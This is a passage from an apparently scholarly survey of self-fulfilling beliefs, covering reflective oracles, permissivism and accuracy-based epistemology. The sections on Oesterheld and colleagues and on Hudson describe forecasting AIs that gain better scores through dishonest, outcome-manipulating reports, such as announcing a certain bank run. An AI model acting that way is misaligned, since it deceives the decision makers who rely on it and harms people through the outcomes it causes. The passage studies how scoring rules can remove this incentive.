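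- Let B be an inductor that no trader can exploit even with enough time to compute A's prices. B meets a stricter standard than necessary, so it is a logical inductor too. A trader with that much time knows on day n whether Lₙ is true, so B's price must tend to 1 on the true liars and to 0 on the false ones.
- The average of the two prices is then close to 3/4 when Lₙ is true and close to 1/4 when it is false. Even a trader with little time can buy at 3/4 and sell at 1/4, and gain about 1/4 on each bet. By waiting for each bet to pay out before making the next, the trader keeps its risk bounded while its gains grow without limit.

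This failure has a different cause from the one in the startup case, where announcing the average changes the chance of success. Here the liar sentences are only about A's prices, so averaging doesn't affect whether they are true. The average is exploitable because anyone can tell from it whether the sentence is true, yet it never gets closer to certainty than about 3/4.

### Reflective oracles

The same question arises in game theory when players try to predict each other. If each player's program simulates the other's, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on, so neither finishes. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) avoid this in *Reflective Oracles* with an idealised device that programs can consult. This *reflective oracle* answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?", where M may toss coins and consult the same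 oracle.

For programs that are certain to finish and to output either 0 or 1, the oracle must meet these conditions:

- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle always answers yes.
- If the probability is less than p, the oracle always answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any probability of a yes.

Suppose a program asks an oracle whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer yes and the program would always output 0. If it were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer no and the program would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the only consistent probability is 1/2, with the oracle answering yes half the time. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a theory of agents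 that learn alongside other learning agents, uses the same example to show how randomness removes the contradiction.

The truth-teller program sends the oracle the same question and outputs the answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no. Let q be the probability that the program outputs 1, which is also the probability that the oracle answers yes. If q is above 1/2, the oracle must always answer yes, so q is 1. If q is below 1/2, the oracle must always answer no, so q is 0. If q is 1/2, the oracle may answer yes half the time, which makes q equal to 1/2. The consistent values of q are therefore 0, 1/2 and 1. With a threshold of p instead of 1/2, they are 0, p and 1, which are also the possible limit points for the daily truth-tellers.

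For oracles, however, the middle value is available. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that we can fix the oracle's answers to any set of questions in advance and still find answers that meet the conditions for all the other questions. So we can fix the answer to the truth-teller program's question as "yes with probability 1/2", which meets the conditions for that question, and the theorem guarantees suitable answers to the rest.

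The graphs from the drawing exercise show why an oracle can always find an answer. Because the oracle can randomise at exactly 1/2, a vertical line fills the jump in each graph, which can then be drawn without lifting the pencil. The liar's graph now crosses the diagonal once, at 1/2, and the truth-teller's graph meets it at 0, 1/2 and 1. The general existence proof uses an extension of Brouwer's theorem that allows such vertical stretches.

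The three values correspond to the equilibria of a simple game. Suppose two drivers each get 1 if they drive on the same side of the road and 0 otherwise. This game has three *Nash equilibria*, which are combinations of strategies where neither player would gain by changing theirs alone. Both can drive on the left, both can drive on the right, or each can choose a side by tossing a fair coin. In the construction by Fallenstein and colleagues, each driver's program in effect queries the oracle about whether the other drives on the right with probability above 1/2, then drives on the right if the answer is yes and on the left if it is no. The two programs together work like a truth-teller sentence, except that each depends on the other instead of directly on itself.

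The liar corresponds to Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. In its only equilibrium, each player chooses heads half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players who consult a reflective oracle always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that leads them to play it. Requiring the oracle to be reflective therefore doesn't rule out any of the drivers' three equilibria, including the one where they meet head-on half the time.

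Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, extend the idea to players who learn about each other as they play. They describe a reflective oracle as selecting a fixed point that all the players know. This shared knowledge matters because two drivers who followed different oracles could end up on different sides of the road, even though each oracle was consistent by itself.

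Their definition also covers programs that may never finish. The oracle must give every program a definite probability of outputting 1, and it may divide the probability that the program runs forever between the outputs 0 and 1 in any way. Consider a program that starts a copy of itself and waits to output whatever the copy outputs. The copy does the same, so the program never outputs anything. Similarly, the learner in Kripke's construction never decides whether the truth-teller is true. An oracle may give this program any probability from 0 to 1, so it has as many consistent values as Leap.

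Wyeth and colleagues discuss a reflective oracle that is *limit-computable*, which means a program can produce a sequence of guesses that converge to the oracle's probabilities, although we can't tell at any stage how close the guesses are. Such a program fixes a value for each truth-teller, but a different reflective oracle would give different values and satisfy the definition of a reflective oracle equally well.

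The most recent work, *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum 2026), takes the choice of reflective oracle as given and studies a predictor that is optimal relative to that oracle. The paper compares the predictor with every hypothesis that a program consulting the oracle can express. On any sequence of data, the predictor's total score falls behind each hypothesis's score by at most a fixed amount, which is larger for hypotheses that take longer to describe.

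This guarantee doesn't determine which oracle to start with. The hypothesis built from the truth-teller program predicts an endless run of 1s if the chosen oracle gives the program a probability of 1, and an endless run of 0s if it gives a probability of 0. In both cases, the predictor is optimal relative to a set of competitors that depends partly on the oracle.

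## The view that any self-consistent credence may be held

Neither the Principal Principle nor the ban on exploitable beliefs settles which self-consistent credence to hold, and perhaps no other requirement of rationality does either. If so, the founder's oracle could report either 0.1 or 0.9 without making a mistake. Raleigh's *Another Argument against Uniqueness* gives two principles that together express this view. If you know that holding credence n in a claim would give it a probability of n, you may hold credence n. If you know that it would give the claim some other probability, you may not. (Raleigh makes an exception for people with misleading evidence about what counts as a good reason.) The first principle permits every self-consistent credence, and the second rules out all others.

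### Conditionalization

Standard Bayesian theory appears to give a more definite answer. On this theory, rational credences change only by *conditionalization*, which means that after learning E, your credence in A should equal your earlier credence in A conditional on E. So if you learn that a mind reader will apply some reaction function to your credence, you should end at whichever fixed point conditionalizing takes you to. According to Reaber, anyone who satisfies the Principal Principle will reach a fixed point.

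Reaber first complains that this answer is "strangely uninformative". Suppose two people hear about the threshold truth-teller for the first time. One had always assumed they would be confident in such a sentence, and the other had assumed they would doubt it. The first conditionalizes to 1 and the second to 0. The theory permits both, because each result follows from that person's earlier conditional credences, and the theory doesn't settle what those should have been.

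The second complaint is that the answer is wrong for people who are unsure whether they will react rationally. Suppose f has fixed points at 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, and f(0) = 0.9. You don't yet know that a mind reader will use f to set the chance of A. You are 99% sure that if you found out, you would drop your credence in A to 0 and leave it there. Your credence in A on the supposition that you find out should be about 0.9, because you expect to react irrationally and so raise the chance to 0.9.

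Now you do find out, and conditionalizing takes your credence to about 0.9. But you are almost certain that if you react rationally now, you will still be rational when the mind reader measures your credence, so the chance will be 0.45, 0.5 or 0.55. If conditionalizing were the rational reaction, you would rationally hold a credence of about 0.9 in a claim while expecting its chance to be near 1/2. That violates the Principal Principle, so it can't be the rational reaction.

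A defender could say that we have described the evidence incompletely, because you also learn how you react to it. Reaber replies that the rule is then circular, since you would have to know your new credence before you could use the rule to find it. Perhaps every rational change of credence must look like conditionalization afterwards, but that doesn't help someone who is still deciding which credence to adopt. Reaber is inclined to think that rationality has no informative answer to the selection problem, but admits that the arguments against particular answers are weak.

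### Velleman's epistemic freedom

David Velleman reached a similar position from a theory of intention. Holton explains in *Free Will XV* that Velleman takes an intention to be a self-fulfilling belief: you believe that you will do something as a result of having that very belief. In *Velleman on Intention*, another set of lecture notes, Holton (2009) explains why Velleman adds that a desire must motivate the belief. An insomniac may lie awake because he believes that he won't fall asleep, without intending to stay awake. If he believes this because he *wants* to stay awake, the belief looks much more like an intention.

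Velleman distinguishes two ways the future can be open. It is causally open if the present state of the world and the laws of nature don't determine what will happen. It is epistemically open if there is no particular way we must describe it to be correct. Someone deciding between tea and coffee can correctly think "I will have tea" or "I will have coffee", provided that whichever thought they have makes itself true. On Holton's reading, Velleman holds that we have this epistemic freedom but not the causal kind.

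In *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, Fernandes groups Velleman's account with one by Joyce and Ismael because both rely on an ability to form justified beliefs that evidence does not constrain. Both use the gap between a person's evidence and their decision to explain why the decision seems free.

The argument, applied to the selection problem, is that evidence normally requires a belief because the alternatives would probably be false. If each of several beliefs would be true once held, this reason for requiring one of them no longer applies. *Intention as Faith* (Langton 2004) opens with an example of this from William James, in which a climber can escape only by a terrible leap. If he trusts himself, he jumps well and survives, and if he doubts, he hesitates, loses strength and falls, so he is right about what will happen to him in either case.

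### Must the evidence come first?

Reaber lists Cian Dorr, Rae Langton, Kieran Setiya and Sarah Paul among the critics of this position. They insist that a rational belief must be formed in response to evidence, so the evidence must come before the belief. Laila's classmate knows that she will say yes if he believes she will, and no if he doesn't. He can't work out her answer from this until he knows what he believes. Once he expected a yes, he would have excellent grounds for expecting it, but by the critics' standard those grounds would come too late to make his belief rational.

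This requirement favors a refusal. If the classmate waits for evidence before he believes anything, Laila will say no, and once he notices that he doesn't expect a yes, he will have good evidence that she will refuse.

Holton divides Langton's worries about Velleman into one about what people can believe and one about what they should believe. Suppose that a box contains a card that has whatever colour you believe it has. Can you form a belief about its colour just because you are confident that the belief will come true? And if you can, should you? Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, but someone who picks a colour seems to be making the world fit the belief.

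Raleigh notes that someone can be permitted to hold a belief without being able to adopt it at will, so inability would not show that the belief is irrational. The worry about fit is harder to answer, but if you come to believe that the card is red, your belief fits the world as well as any belief could. The case is unusual only in that the belief comes before the fact.

Langton also objects to Velleman's claim that intentions fulfil themselves because people want to know what they are doing. On this account, your belief that you will buy butter leads you to buy it because buying it makes you right about yourself. But if someone asked whether you put the butter in your basket in order to know what you were doing, you would surely say no. If Velleman were right, people would be wrong about their own reasons whenever they act on an intention. This is a serious objection to his theory of intention,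 but the argument about evidence doesn't rely on that theory, because Laila's answer depends on what her classmate believes, whether or not his belief is an intention.

Reaber reports Velleman's reply that the demand for prior evidence is a prejudice, formed by overgeneralizing from cases where beliefs don't affect their own truth. In those cases, a belief without evidence is true only by luck. The classmate takes no such risk, since he knows in advance that he will be right. Reaber finds few arguments on either side.

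In Promotion, where the only self-consistent credence is 1/2, Alice can meet the critics' demand if she expects to be rational. She can then predict that her credence will be 1/2, and this prediction gives her evidence in advance that her chance will be 1/2. The critics therefore need not forbid her to move to 1/2, even though her chance becomes 1/2 only when her credence does. For the threshold truth-teller, she can predict by the same reasoning only that her credence will be 0 or 1. To go further she needs evidence about which of the two she will hold, and there may be none until she holds it.

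### Changing one's mind without new evidence

Reaber uses *spontaneous belief change* to mean a change in belief that isn't a response to any experience. In the simplest case, a credence moves to a fixed point exactly when the mind reader measures it.

Suppose that the threshold truth-teller is about your credence at noon. All morning you think it 40% likely that at noon you will be certain that the sentence is true, and 60% likely that you will be certain that it is false. Your credence in the sentence is therefore 0.4. At noon no news arrives, but your credence jumps to 1, and the sentence is true. (To avoid relying on perfect timing, Reaber allows the measurement to take place whenever the credence first leaves some range.)

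It is hard to say when you were irrational. In the morning your credence equalled the chance you expected, and at noon it equalled the actual chance. You also satisfied van Fraassen's *Reflection Principle*, which requires that, supposing you will later have credence c in a claim, your present credence in it be c. We could describe the jump afterwards as conditionalizing on the fact that your credence at noon was 1, though you didn't learn that fact first and then adjust your credence to it.

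Your credence might also move to a fixed point earlier, such as an hour before noon, and stay there. Reaber thinks this can be rational if you have good reason to expect it to stay, for example because your credences have always stayed put in similar cases.

Reaber offers two arguments that such changes can be rational and says that neither is decisive. The first is that someone who has not moved to a fixed point by noon will be irrational at noon, and one would hope that rationality at least permits the move that would make them rational. This assumes that there is always a rational way out, but Reaber argues in the same paper that nobody has shown theoretical dilemmas to be strictly impossible. A critic could therefore classify the threshold truth-teller as a dilemma, at least for anyone who lacks evidence about where they will end up. The critic would then have to treat it like the threshold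 liar, even though the liar has no self-consistent credence and the truth-teller has two.

The second argument is that a ban on spontaneous change would not make beliefs truer, more accurate, more reliable or better calibrated, and these are the values that usually explain the rules of rationality. A critic could reply that responding to evidence is valuable in itself, but this view gives up the most familiar explanation of why evidence matters, which is that it leads to true beliefs.

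Some followers of the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe may already be committed to accepting spontaneous changes in belief. Anscombe held that people who act intentionally know what they are doing without observing it. If you can act intentionally on the spur of the moment, your belief about what you are doing must also appear on the spur of the moment.

Reaber's last example brings such a change close to an ordinary decision. The king of Mars has captured you and made you his adviser. Each morning you read a prisoner's case history, the king finds out your credence that the prisoner will be executed, and he then has the prisoner executed with a chance equal to that credence. The reaction function is the same as in Leap, so you can't be wrong. Reaber suspects that at first you could not bring your credences into line with what you want for the prisoners, but that after many days you might come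 to think of yourself as deciding their fates. (Whether your wishes *ought* to settle your credence is a separate question.)

A comparable case is pressing 7 on a remote control, which gives you the belief that you will be watching channel 7. Everyone accepts that belief as rational, because your action makes it true. If the king simply asks for your credence, your answer is an action too, and it is hard to say what important difference remains. Reaber leaves the question open, and concedes that a change you could not predict may seem too much like an accident to count as a decision.

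### Does evidence ever permit more than one attitude?

The same cases appear in a larger dispute about whether two people with the same total evidence can rationally disagree. *Uniqueness* is the thesis that they can't both be ideally rational if they hold different attitudes to the same claim, and *permissivists* deny it. Horowitz, Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2023), in *Are You Now, Or Have You Ever Been, An Impermissivist?*, count over 80 papers on the dispute since the work of Roger White.

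Permissivists often point to jurors who hear the same testimony and reach different verdicts. Ross (2021) answers in *Alleged Counterexamples to Uniqueness* that real jurors bring different memories to the trial and so have different evidence. If their evidence were identical, one of them might have made a subtle mistake, and would then be reasonable but not *ideally* rational.

These answers don't work for a case Ross takes from Matthew Kopec and Michael Titelbaum. God offers to make it rain in Canberra tomorrow if you believe it will, and to keep it dry if you believe it won't. You rationally trust the offer. You can then believe either that it will rain or that it won't, and you will be right. The case has only one person and one body of evidence, and neither belief involves a mistake. Kopec had already used a self-fulfilling belief as a counterexample to uniqueness in 2015.

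Drake (2017), in *Doxastic Permissiveness and the Promise of Truth*, describes a patient, Ian, who will survive an illness if he believes he will survive and die if he believes he won't. If Ian had to suspend judgement, he would have to take the only attitude that doesn't guarantee him a true belief. Drake uses the case against the natural reply that you should suspend judgement when your reasons for two beliefs are equally strong, which seems right when a car pulls into your driveway and two of your friends own cars just like it.

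Ian's interest in staying alive might distort our judgement of the case, so Drake stipulates that survival would leave him with such a poor quality of life that he is torn about whether he wants it. Drake also adds a second example without such stakes, in which Hannah tries a handstand on a whim. She doesn't care whether she succeeds, but she likes to have true beliefs, and she knows that her belief will determine the result. She decides to believe that she will fail, and it is difficult to see what she has done wrong.

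One of White's main arguments for uniqueness also does not apply to Ian's case. White argues that if the evidence permitted either of two beliefs, forming one of them would be no better than taking a pill that induces a belief at random. White allows an exception where you could reasonably expect a randomly chosen pill to lead you to the truth. In Ian's case, either pill would. Drake concludes that concern for truth, which usually motivates uniqueness, counts against it here.

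In Raleigh's main example, a robot has just been switched on, and all of its beliefs so far are built in. One of them is that the sentence "I have at least one belief that isn't built in" is currently false. The robot also knows that if it newly came to believe this sentence, the sentence would be true. Raleigh concludes that the robot may either keep its built-in disbelief or form the new belief. Forming the belief would itself make it true, without any action by a mind reader or a god, so there would be no delay during which the belief was false.

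An opponent may object that this judges beliefs by their consequences, which in other cases could recommend believing one falsehood in order to gain many truths. Raleigh's principle doesn't commit anyone to that, because it considers only how a belief affects *its own* truth. The opposite view, that only the evidence about how things stand now matters, has the unwelcome result that if you had excellent evidence for "It is raining and I don't believe that it is raining", you could rationally believe it, although you know that believing it would make it false.

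Defenders of uniqueness could instead separate evidence from other reasons. They might say that "It will be true if I believe it" isn't evidence that Ian will survive, so the case doesn't show that his *evidence* permits two beliefs. Drake doubts that this reply would satisfy them, since the dispute was about what rationality permits, and the reply still allows Ian to rationally hold either belief.

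Ross accepts the rain case as a counterexample and restricts uniqueness to attitudes whose accuracy doesn't depend on whether the person holds them. Ross considers this a small concession, because the main worry behind uniqueness is that rational beliefs would otherwise be objectionably arbitrary, and self-fulfilling beliefs aren't arbitrary in that way. The narrowed thesis still covers disagreements between jurors, scientists and philosophers, but not the threshold truth-teller or the founder's startup. Someone can therefore defend uniqueness almost everywhere and still allow any self-consistent credence in those two cases.

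A more radical reply is that the norms of rational belief don't govern self-fulfilling beliefs, because those norms are about tracking facts that hold independently of what we believe. If so, they neither permit nor forbid any credence in the rain case. But the same reasoning would exempt Promotion, where Alice's chance also depends on her credence. She would then break no rule by being 90% sure of a promotion while knowing that this confidence reduces her chance to 10%. Ross's narrower thesis avoids this result because it drops only the demand that at most one attitude be rational, so a credence that makes itself wrong can still be irrational.

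## The view that accuracy decides

Two credences can both match the chance they produce and still differ in how close they come to the truth. If Bob is certain that he will clear the chasm in Leap, he clears it, and his credence is perfectly accurate. If his credence is 1/2, his chance of clearing it is also 1/2, but whether he clears it or falls, his credence is halfway from the truth. Someone who thinks that accuracy is the aim of rational credence can therefore tell him to be certain one way or the other.

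### Why the extremes score best

The *Brier score* measures accuracy by the squared difference between a credence and the truth, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. It works as a penalty, so lower is better. A credence of 0.9 costs 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false. If the chance of the claim is q, someone with credence x has an expected penalty of

q(1 − x)² + (1 − q)x² = (x − q)² + q(1 − q).

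The first term on the right is the penalty for a forecast that differs from the chance, q. The second is the penalty that remains even for a forecaster who knows q, and it is largest when q is 1/2. If the forecast doesn't affect q, the forecaster can reduce only the first term, by reporting their real credence. This makes the Brier score a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that honest reports have the best expected score as long as the report doesn't influence the outcome. A forecaster who influences the outcome can also reduce the second term by making the outcome more predictable.

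At a fixed point p the first term is zero, so the expected penalty is p(1 − p). In the startup example, the expected penalty is 0.09 for forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.16 for a forecast of 0.8. Accuracy therefore rules out 0.8 but doesn't decide between 0.1, which probably ruins the founder, and 0.9, which probably makes her succeed. For the threshold truth-teller, the penalty is zero at both 0 and 1, so accuracy doesn't decide between them either.

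Other scoring rules can break the tie in the startup example. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that under any strictly proper rule (one where only the honest report is best), a fixed point between two others always scores worse than at least one of them. So no such rule selects 0.8. Some rules give honest reports of high probabilities better scores than honest reports of low ones, and these select 0.9, while rules that do the reverse select 0.1. The choice between 0.9 and 0.1 therefore depends on which rule the designer picks, not on accuracy alone.

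### Greaves's verdicts on Leap

Greaves treats choosing a credence as a decision whose only goal is accuracy, and compares several theories of how to make it. On the evidential theory, Bob rates each credence by how accurate he would expect it to be if he learned that he held it. If he learned that his credence was x, he would know that his chance was x and expect a penalty of x(1 − x). This penalty is 0.25 at a credence of 1/2 and zero only at 0 and 1, so the theory permits only those two credences.

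The causal theory rates each credence by the accuracy that adopting it would bring about. Bob's credence causes his chance, so the calculation and the verdict are the same. Carr says in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* that Greaves regards this verdict as correct because only an extreme credence is sure to match the truth perfectly.

According to the deliberational theory, Bob should also take account of what he learns about himself while he deliberates. As he comes to expect that he will adopt a certain credence, he recalculates which credence is best, and he may stop only at one that still looks best once he expects to hold it. This requirement doesn't change the result in Leap, because the penalty for adopting x is x(1 − x) whatever credence he expects to adopt.

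The choice between the causal and evidential theories does matter when the credence and the chance are merely correlated. Suppose that yesterday someone predicted Bob's credence and set his chance to match. Nothing he does now can change the chance, so according to the causal theory his best credence is his estimate of the existing chance. If he expects to end up with a credence of 0.3, he thinks the chance is 0.3 and has no reason to move. His deliberation can therefore settle on any self-consistent credence, as Oesterheld and colleagues observe about cases of this kind, whereas the evidential theory still permits only 0 and 1. How far accuracy narrows the options therefore depends partly on whether credences cause the chances or only indicate them.

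### Forecasts that beat every fixed point

So far we have compared only fixed points with each other, but a forecast that isn't a fixed point can have a better expected Brier score. If the founder's oracle announces 0 or 1, the forecast is off from the resulting chance by only 0.05, and the expected penalty is 0.05. This is lower than the 0.09 expected from the honest forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9. Announcing 0 instead of 0.1 adds only 0.0025 to the penalty for missing the chance, and it reduces the part due to the outcome's unpredictability from 0.09 to 0.0475.

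The logarithmic score, another common proper scoring rule, sets the penalty at minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happens. The penalty is infinite for anyone who is certain of something false, so the rule deters forecasts of exactly 0 or 1. Under this rule, the startup forecast with the lowest expected penalty is about 0.975, which produces a chance of about 0.944. That forecast suits the founder, but only because of the exact shape of the reaction function near its two ends.

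Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw money partly in response to the forecast, and the chance of a run after a forecast of p is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The honest forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. But if the newspaper announces that a run is certain, the chance of one rises to 0.946, and the expected Brier penalty is 0.054, lower than for any other forecast. An AI that optimized only for its Brier score would therefore announce that a run is certain and very probably cause one.

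The trouble can arise even when there is only one fixed point. Suppose Bob's chance is 0.9 times his credence, plus 0.05. The only fixed point is 1/2, where he expects a penalty of 0.25. If he is certain of success, his chance is 0.95 and he expects a penalty of only 0.05. The first theorem in the paper by Oesterheld and colleagues generalises this example. For every strictly proper scoring rule and every credence strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reaction function that has this credence as its only fixed point but gives some other report a better expected score.

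The proof starts from Leap, where every credence is a fixed point and, because the scoring rule is strictly proper, some credence q scores better than the chosen credence p. It then pulls all the chances slightly towards p, so that p becomes the only fixed point. If the pull is weak enough, q differs only slightly from the resulting chance and keeps most of its advantage over p. In this new case, any change in the forecast changes the chance by a smaller amount.

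Their second theorem shows that such cases are typical. If we draw a smooth reaction function at random, from a distribution that doesn't favour special values or slopes, then with probability 1 no fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is the best-scoring report. For the Brier score we can see why by changing an honest report slightly. The cost of missing the chance grows with the square of the error, so for a tiny change it is negligible. But the change also shifts the chance, and the cost of unpredictability changes in proportion to

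f′(p) × (1 − 2p),

where f′(p) is the slope of the reaction function at the fixed point. Unless the slope is zero or p is exactly 1/2, a small lie in one direction improves the expected score.

Promotion is one of the exceptions because its fixed point is exactly 1/2. If Alice's boss promotes fewer people, so that her chance is 0.6 × (1 − x), it is no longer an exception. Her only self-consistent credence is then 0.375, but her most accurate credence is about 0.41, which gives her a chance of about 0.35. Her slight overconfidence makes it more predictable that the boss will pass her over.

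### How far the best-scoring report can be from the truth

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove limits on the error. Suppose that changing the forecast by one percentage point never changes the chance by more than s percentage points. Under the Brier score, the best-scoring report then differs from the chance it produces by at most s times the report's distance from 1/2, and so by at most s/2. A forecaster with little influence (say s = 0.1) can miss by at most 5 percentage points. Under the logarithmic score, the limit is about 0.22 × s. If s is below 1, there is only one fixed point, and the report that scores best under the Brier score lies within s/(2 − 2s) of it.

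A limit of s/2 is still large when the forecaster has a lot of influence. If the chance moves half as much as the forecast and the fixed point is 1/2, every report has an expected Brier penalty of 0.25. A forecaster who announces certainty that the event will happen makes its true chance 0.75, but has the same expected penalty as one who honestly reports 1/2. With slightly more influence, announcing certainty has a strictly lower expected penalty.

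For a yes-or-no event, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as we like, provided we know a limit on the forecaster's influence. The rule in the proof makes the stakes grow exponentially with the forecast, so the penalty for a small misreport always outweighs the gain from influencing the outcome. But such a rule might pay a forecaster millions of dollars for precision near 2/3 and a few cents for the same precision near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this guarantee must have similarly extreme variation in stakes. The exponential rule also still rewards some fixed points more than others.

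With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, because many different forecasts would score equally well if they were honest. If the forecaster switches from one of these to another, the world may react in a way that makes the outcome more predictable, and the forecaster gains from that reaction without reporting the more predictable distribution. With only two outcomes, a forecast can only go up or down, and a designer can make the error as small as desired by making the score steep enough along that line. The smallest error a designer can guarantee for three outcomes grows at least in proportion to the forecaster's influence, when that influence is small.

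In numerical experiments, Oesterheld and colleagues used the Brier score and reaction functions that were straight lines or their equivalent in more dimensions. For two outcomes, the worst errors reached the theoretical limit whenever the influence s was 1/2 or less. For five outcomes, they generated 1,000 random reaction functions and found the best-scoring report for 948 of them; the other runs took too long. The Euclidean distance between the forecast and the resulting chances averaged 0.10 and was above 0.138 in a quarter of the runs. These toy models don't show how much a real forecaster would misreport, but they do show that simple reaction functions can produce substantial errors.

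The incentive comes from letting the forecaster choose a report for its effect on the outcome. Training that ignores this effect removes the incentive and, under suitable conditions, leads to a fixed point, but accuracy then no longer determines which one.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, tries to remove the incentive by changing both the question and the score. In one example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. Patients of a certain type have a 90% risk without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast is self-consistent, because a forecast above 70% lowers the risk to 20%, and a forecast of 70% or less leaves it at 90%. The most accurate forecast is exactly 70%, which leaves these patients without the extra care.

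The unit could instead ask for two forecasts, one assuming the patient gets extra care and one assuming they don't. If forecasts affect the outcome only through the choice of treatment, neither can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating. But a forecaster can still influence which treatment the unit chooses. The outcome is more predictable without extra care, so a forecaster who wants a good score can falsely claim that the care would raise the risk above 90%. The unit then withholds the care, so nobody can test the claim. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all actions and outcomes alike can prevent this kind of manipulation by a single forecaster.

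Hudson shows that using two or more forecasters can avoid this result. Each forecaster is paid their own score minus the average score of the others, so the payments always sum to zero. If the unit withholds care and the outcome becomes easier to predict, everyone's score improves equally and nobody gains. A forecaster can profit only by being more accurate than the others about the treatment the unit actually chooses.

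The decision maker also needs a suitable rule for combining the reports, such as judging each action by the most favourable forecast it receives. If one forecaster exaggerates how good an action is and the decision maker takes it, another can gain by reporting honestly. If one understates how good the best action is, another can gain by reporting honestly and so getting the decision maker to take it. In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the action they would prefer if they knew the true probabilities, and all the forecasts for that action are honest. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat everyone and everything alike, only zero-sum rules of this form can achieve this.

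These theorems assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Forecasts for actions the decision maker doesn't take can remain somewhat wrong, unless the decision maker sometimes takes other actions at random. In a toy simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson trained models with and without the zero-sum score. Without it, the models became more accurate about the actions the decision maker took but less accurate about the actions overall, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early. With the zero-sum score, accuracy and results both kept improving. The score also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned to manipulate.

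This method works for the founder only if she can turn the reactions to the forecast into actions that she chooses. She could ask how likely success is if her team works weekends and the investors commit a fixed sum. But if their morale and generosity depend on the published number, several forecasts remain self-consistent even when she specifies her own action. Two forecasters who agree on any of those numbers each receive a payment of zero, so neither gains by choosing a more predictable one. Joint scoring therefore removes the incentive to manipulate by removing the preference for predictable outcomes, which the accuracy view relies on to choose between fixed points.

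### Certainty against the evidence

Adopting a credence privately deceives no one, so one might accept choosing private credences for their accuracy. Greaves's Imps case shows how strange the results can be. Emily sees a child in front of her. Ten other children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out to play with a chance of 1 − 0.5x, where x is her credence that the child in front of her exists. If she is certain that the child exists, each of the ten has a 1/2 chance of coming out, and her total expected Brier penalty is 10 × 0.25, or 2.5. If she is instead certain that no child is in front of her, all ten will come out. She can be certain of that too, so her only penalty is 1, for denying what she sees.

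Richard Pettigrew, who defends accuracy as the sole basis of rational credence, accepts the strange verdict and explains away our resistance to it. According to Marxen's *Epistemic Utility Theory’s Difficult Future*, his explanation is that we normally judge a credence by whether it fits the evidence, which is easier than calculating expected accuracy and almost always gives the same answer. On this view, the shortcut fails only in bizarre cases where a credence affects its own accuracy, and we shouldn't trust our intuitions about those cases.

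Marxen replies with more ordinary cases. In Painful Prep, a student, Sony, must take a mathematics course that will go well if he first does some unpleasant preparation. He will prepare unless he becomes highly confident that the course will go badly, and his record gives him a 50% chance of avoiding this pessimism. It seems rational for him to have a credence of 0.5 that he will do badly. His expected penalty is then 0.25, because his credence will be halfway from the truth either way. But if he becomes certain that he will do badly, he will almost certainly skip the preparation and do badly, so his expected penalty is close to zero. On the accuracy view, he therefore should not hold the credence of 0.5 that his evidence supports.

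The story leaves some doubt about which credences are self-consistent. If a credence of 0.5 that he will do badly is low enough to keep Sony from becoming pessimistic, he will probably prepare and do well, so 0.5 is too high. For 0.5 to be self-consistent, we have to suppose that he might still become pessimistic later. Confidence that he will do well might also be very accurate, and then the accuracy view would permit hope as well as despair.

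Marxen's next case avoids both problems. About 40% of Friedrich's working days are terrible, because of his workload, his commute or his boss. Whenever he is certain that a day will be terrible, the thought depresses him enough to make it terrible. Being certain that the day will be fine doesn't help much. He has roughly two self-consistent credences, 0.4 and 1, with expected penalties of 0.24 and 0. His records support 0.4, but the accuracy view requires him to be certain of a terrible day. In another of Marxen's cases, the view requires a basketball player who makes about 30% of her shots to be certain that she will miss, because that certainty would spoil her technique.

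The error also spreads to Sony's other credences. If he is certain that he will do badly, he should be nearly certain that his average grade will fall and that his parents will be frustrated, and these credences will be accurate too. Marxen concludes that such cases are too common for Pettigrew's explanation to work, since a shortcut that failed this often would not be a good one. One plausible case is enough to show that the verdict doesn't depend on mind-reading children, though we could question how often a person's certainty has such a reliable effect.

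James Joyce offers a different defence, which Marxen also reports. A more accurate credence disqualifies a less accurate one only if it is *ratifiable*, meaning that it still looks most accurate to someone who has adopted it. In Imps, Emily's denial that a child is in front of her isn't ratifiable, because once she has made it she can see that believing in all eleven children would be more accurate. Her denial therefore doesn't count against trusting her eyes. In the startup case, forecasts of 0 and 1 aren't ratifiable either, so they can't disqualify 0.1 and 0.9, although these two still disqualify 0.8. But Friedrich's certainty is ratifiable, because once he has it the day will be terrible. Joyce's condition thus removes the incentive to hold a credence one knows to be wrong, but Friedrich is still required to be pessimistic.

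### Should a credence get credit for making itself accurate?

These verdicts are all based on how accurate a credence would be if the person adopted it. In *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, Konek and Levinstein argue that this is the right way to judge the act of adopting a credence, but that epistemic rationality concerns the state of having one, which should be judged differently.

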